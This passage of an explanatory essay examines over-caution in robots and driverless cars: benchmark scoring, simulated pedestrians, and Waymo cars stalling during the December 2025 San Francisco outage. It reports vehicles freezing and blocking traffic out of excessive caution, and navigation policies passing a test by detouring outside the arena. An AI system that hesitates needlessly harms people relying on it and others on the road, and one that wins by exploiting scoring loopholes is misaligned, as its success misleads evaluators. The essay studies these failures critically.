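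Driving benchmarks usually combine progress and collisions into one number, which sets how much progress makes up for a collision. For years, the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems, multiplied the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each offence. A car that never moved scored zero. Hitting a pedestrian halved the score, so a car that hit one and finished the route scored 50, the same as a car that drove perfectly to the halfway point and stopped for good. Few people would consider those outcomes equally good on a real street, so the two parts of the score are more informative than their product.

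The nuPlan benchmark compares the car's progress with that of the human driver in the same recorded scene. A car loses no points for waiting where the human waited, but it scores zero if it hardly moves when the human drove on. This comparison comes closer to separating justified from excessive caution, although it assumes the recorded driver chose sensibly.

### How the simulated people decide the result

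An engineer can check whether a robot needed to stop by restarting the simulation at that moment and sending the robot forward. If the robot gets through safely, the stop looks unnecessary. But the result depends on what the simulated people do as the robot approaches.

In an invented example, a robot enters openings that one person has to widen for it. On a real concourse, 95 people in 100 step aside and the robot stops for four of the other five, so it hits one person in every 100 encounters. In a test that replays recorded pedestrians, nobody steps aside. The robot still stops four times out of five, but it hits 20 people in 100. In a simulator where everybody yields, it hits nobody. The same robot can therefore look reckless in one test and perfect in another. A robot that always hangs back would have few collisions in both.

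The clearest measured example is CrowdAttn, the attention policy that hit people only when they did not react to the robot. Zhu and colleagues used the same pretrained network in both tests, so the difference in collisions came from how the people behaved. SARL deteriorated similarly, but they appear to have retrained it for each setting, so that result is harder to interpret.

Francis and colleagues point out that replayed recordings stop being realistic once the robot does something that would have changed people's paths. The recordings typically capture only people's positions on the ground, not the head or shoulder turns that might show they are about to give way.

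The people in Li and Garcke's simulator avoid one another but do not react to the robot. This prevents a policy from succeeding by driving at people until they move. Another reason for such tests, given by Zhu and colleagues, is that pedestrians may overlook a small robot. Both are good reasons to check how a robot behaves when nobody makes way for it. But the test cannot show whether people would have made room if the robot had moved forward, so it cannot detect the freezing Trautman described. Training in this simulator also gives a policy no examples of people making room for it.

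The original version of this test also had no walls, so a robot could leave the arena, go round the crowd and still count as successful. Li and Garcke found that the robot went outside in 16.1 per cent of successful trips with the CrowdNav++ policy, 19.8 per cent with their own policy and 31.8 per cent with ORCA. They then added walls and counted any breach as a collision. With walls, retrained CrowdNav++ policies succeeded in about 74.5 per cent of trips, compared with a published 87.0 per cent without them. The success rate for Li and Garcke's own method was 84.7 per cent, down from 90.6. Long evasive detours are a symptom of the freezing robot problem, and the original test counted many of them as successes.

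People who yield too readily, whether real or simulated, can cause the opposite error. Francis and colleagues report that several robots reliably avoided collisions around their development teams but then collided with visitors. The teams had probably learned, without realising it, to keep out of the way. These are anecdotes from a symposium, but they are a good reason to test robots among strangers.

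A better test would vary how many people yield. Some simulators already allow this, such as HuNavSim, which includes people who react to a robot with indifference, curiosity, fear or aggression. If a robot stops in 30 per cent of encounters whoever it meets, its caution does not depend on what people do. If it stops in 5 per cent of encounters with people who make room and 60 per cent with people who do not, it mostly waits when it needs to. The comparison also works for a bold robot, which should slow down as fewer people yield.

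### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. According to Fortune (2025), a fire at a substation had cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses. Videos showed some cars stopping abruptly with their hazard lights blinking and failing to cross. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them.

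Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. During an outage that put out many lights at once, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited for a reply and added to the congestion, though Waymo says the outage itself was the main cause of the gridlock.

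A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly this can happen. Remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10, so nobody waits long. In an outage they receive 30. The backlog grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour a car that asks for help is behind 300 others and waits 15 minutes. Each request may have been sensible on its own, but the caution became excessive because hundreds of cars followed the same rule at the same time.

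Mobile phone networks failed as well. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire after losing contact with the people who supervise them. A car programmed to wait for a reply also needs a rule for what to do if none comes.

A stationary Waymo car that evening could have been obeying the four-way stop, waiting for an answer or following an order from the company. Waymo suspended the service during the outage and told its cars to pull over and park, after city officials urged residents to stay off the streets. The stops Waymo ordered were justified, and they kept cars out of the way of emergency vehicles. SpaceDaily reported that service resumed on the Sunday.

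Waymo attributes the delays to a confirmation procedure it introduced early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution". This explanation does not involve a learned crash penalty, though training could still have influenced how readily a car asked for help, since Waymo does not explain how its cars make that decision. But a stop that follows a request for confirmation is not evidence that the car learned to stand still from its reward function.

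It is also hard to say how over-cautious the cars were overall. Waymo reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, which shows that most of the fleet was not stuck. The company does not say how many crossings ended in a long wait. Seventy long waits would put the rate at about 1 per cent, and 700 would put it at about 10 per cent. Fortune noted that the number of Waymo cars on the road was also unclear.

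Waymo could judge the value of the confirmation requests from its own records. If remote staff approved the car's plan 999 times in 1,000, the check prevented at most one mistake in that number, and the company could weigh that against the delay. If staff often overruled the car, the problem was too few staff, and removing the check would be dangerous.

The company responded by giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures. As described, the software change gives the car better information without lowering the weight it places on a crash. If the car has data showing that the whole district has lost power, it has less need to determine why one particular light is out.

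A four-way stop is difficult for an overly cautious vehicle even when communications work. Francis and colleagues use it as an example of a situation where someone has to take the initiative, because drivers who all wait for each other can cause a long delay. SpaceDaily described videos of several Waymo cars stuck together at crossroads. More decisive driving might help there, but a useful test of the update would measure near misses as well as waiting time.

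Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, mocked Waymo over the breakdown. But Tesla's driver-assistance system still required a person in the car, who could take over at a dark junction, so its performance that night would not be a fair comparison for a driverless car.

### Whether hesitation causes crashes

The drivers who swerved around stopped cars in San Francisco were in some danger, although a swerve does not count as a crash. To find out whether hesitant vehicles are struck from behind more often, researchers need to compare their rate of such crashes per kilometre with that of human drivers on the same roads at the same times.

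The share of crashes in which a vehicle is hit from behind is a poor substitute. In the invented figures below, each fleet drives the same distance on the same streets.

| Crashes per million kilometres | Human drivers | Automated fleet 1 | Automated fleet 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struck from behind | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| All other crashes | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Fleet 1's cars are hit from behind in three-quarters of their crashes, compared with 30 per cent for human drivers. That share is high only because the fleet avoids most other crashes; its cars are hit from behind no more often than human drivers are. Fleet 2's cars are hit from behind more often than human drivers, and hesitation might be the reason. They are still safer overall than human drivers, but they could be safer still if they stopped only when necessary.

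A fleet with a good overall safety record can therefore still cause harm by hesitating. Waymo cites more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving and says it has a record of improving road safety, but its account of the outage includes no crash rates to support this, and the company is defending its own service. Even an accurate crash total would leave out some of the harm from a stalled car. If two other vehicles collide while steering around it, or an ambulance arrives late because it blocks the road, the stalled car may have no crash on its own record.
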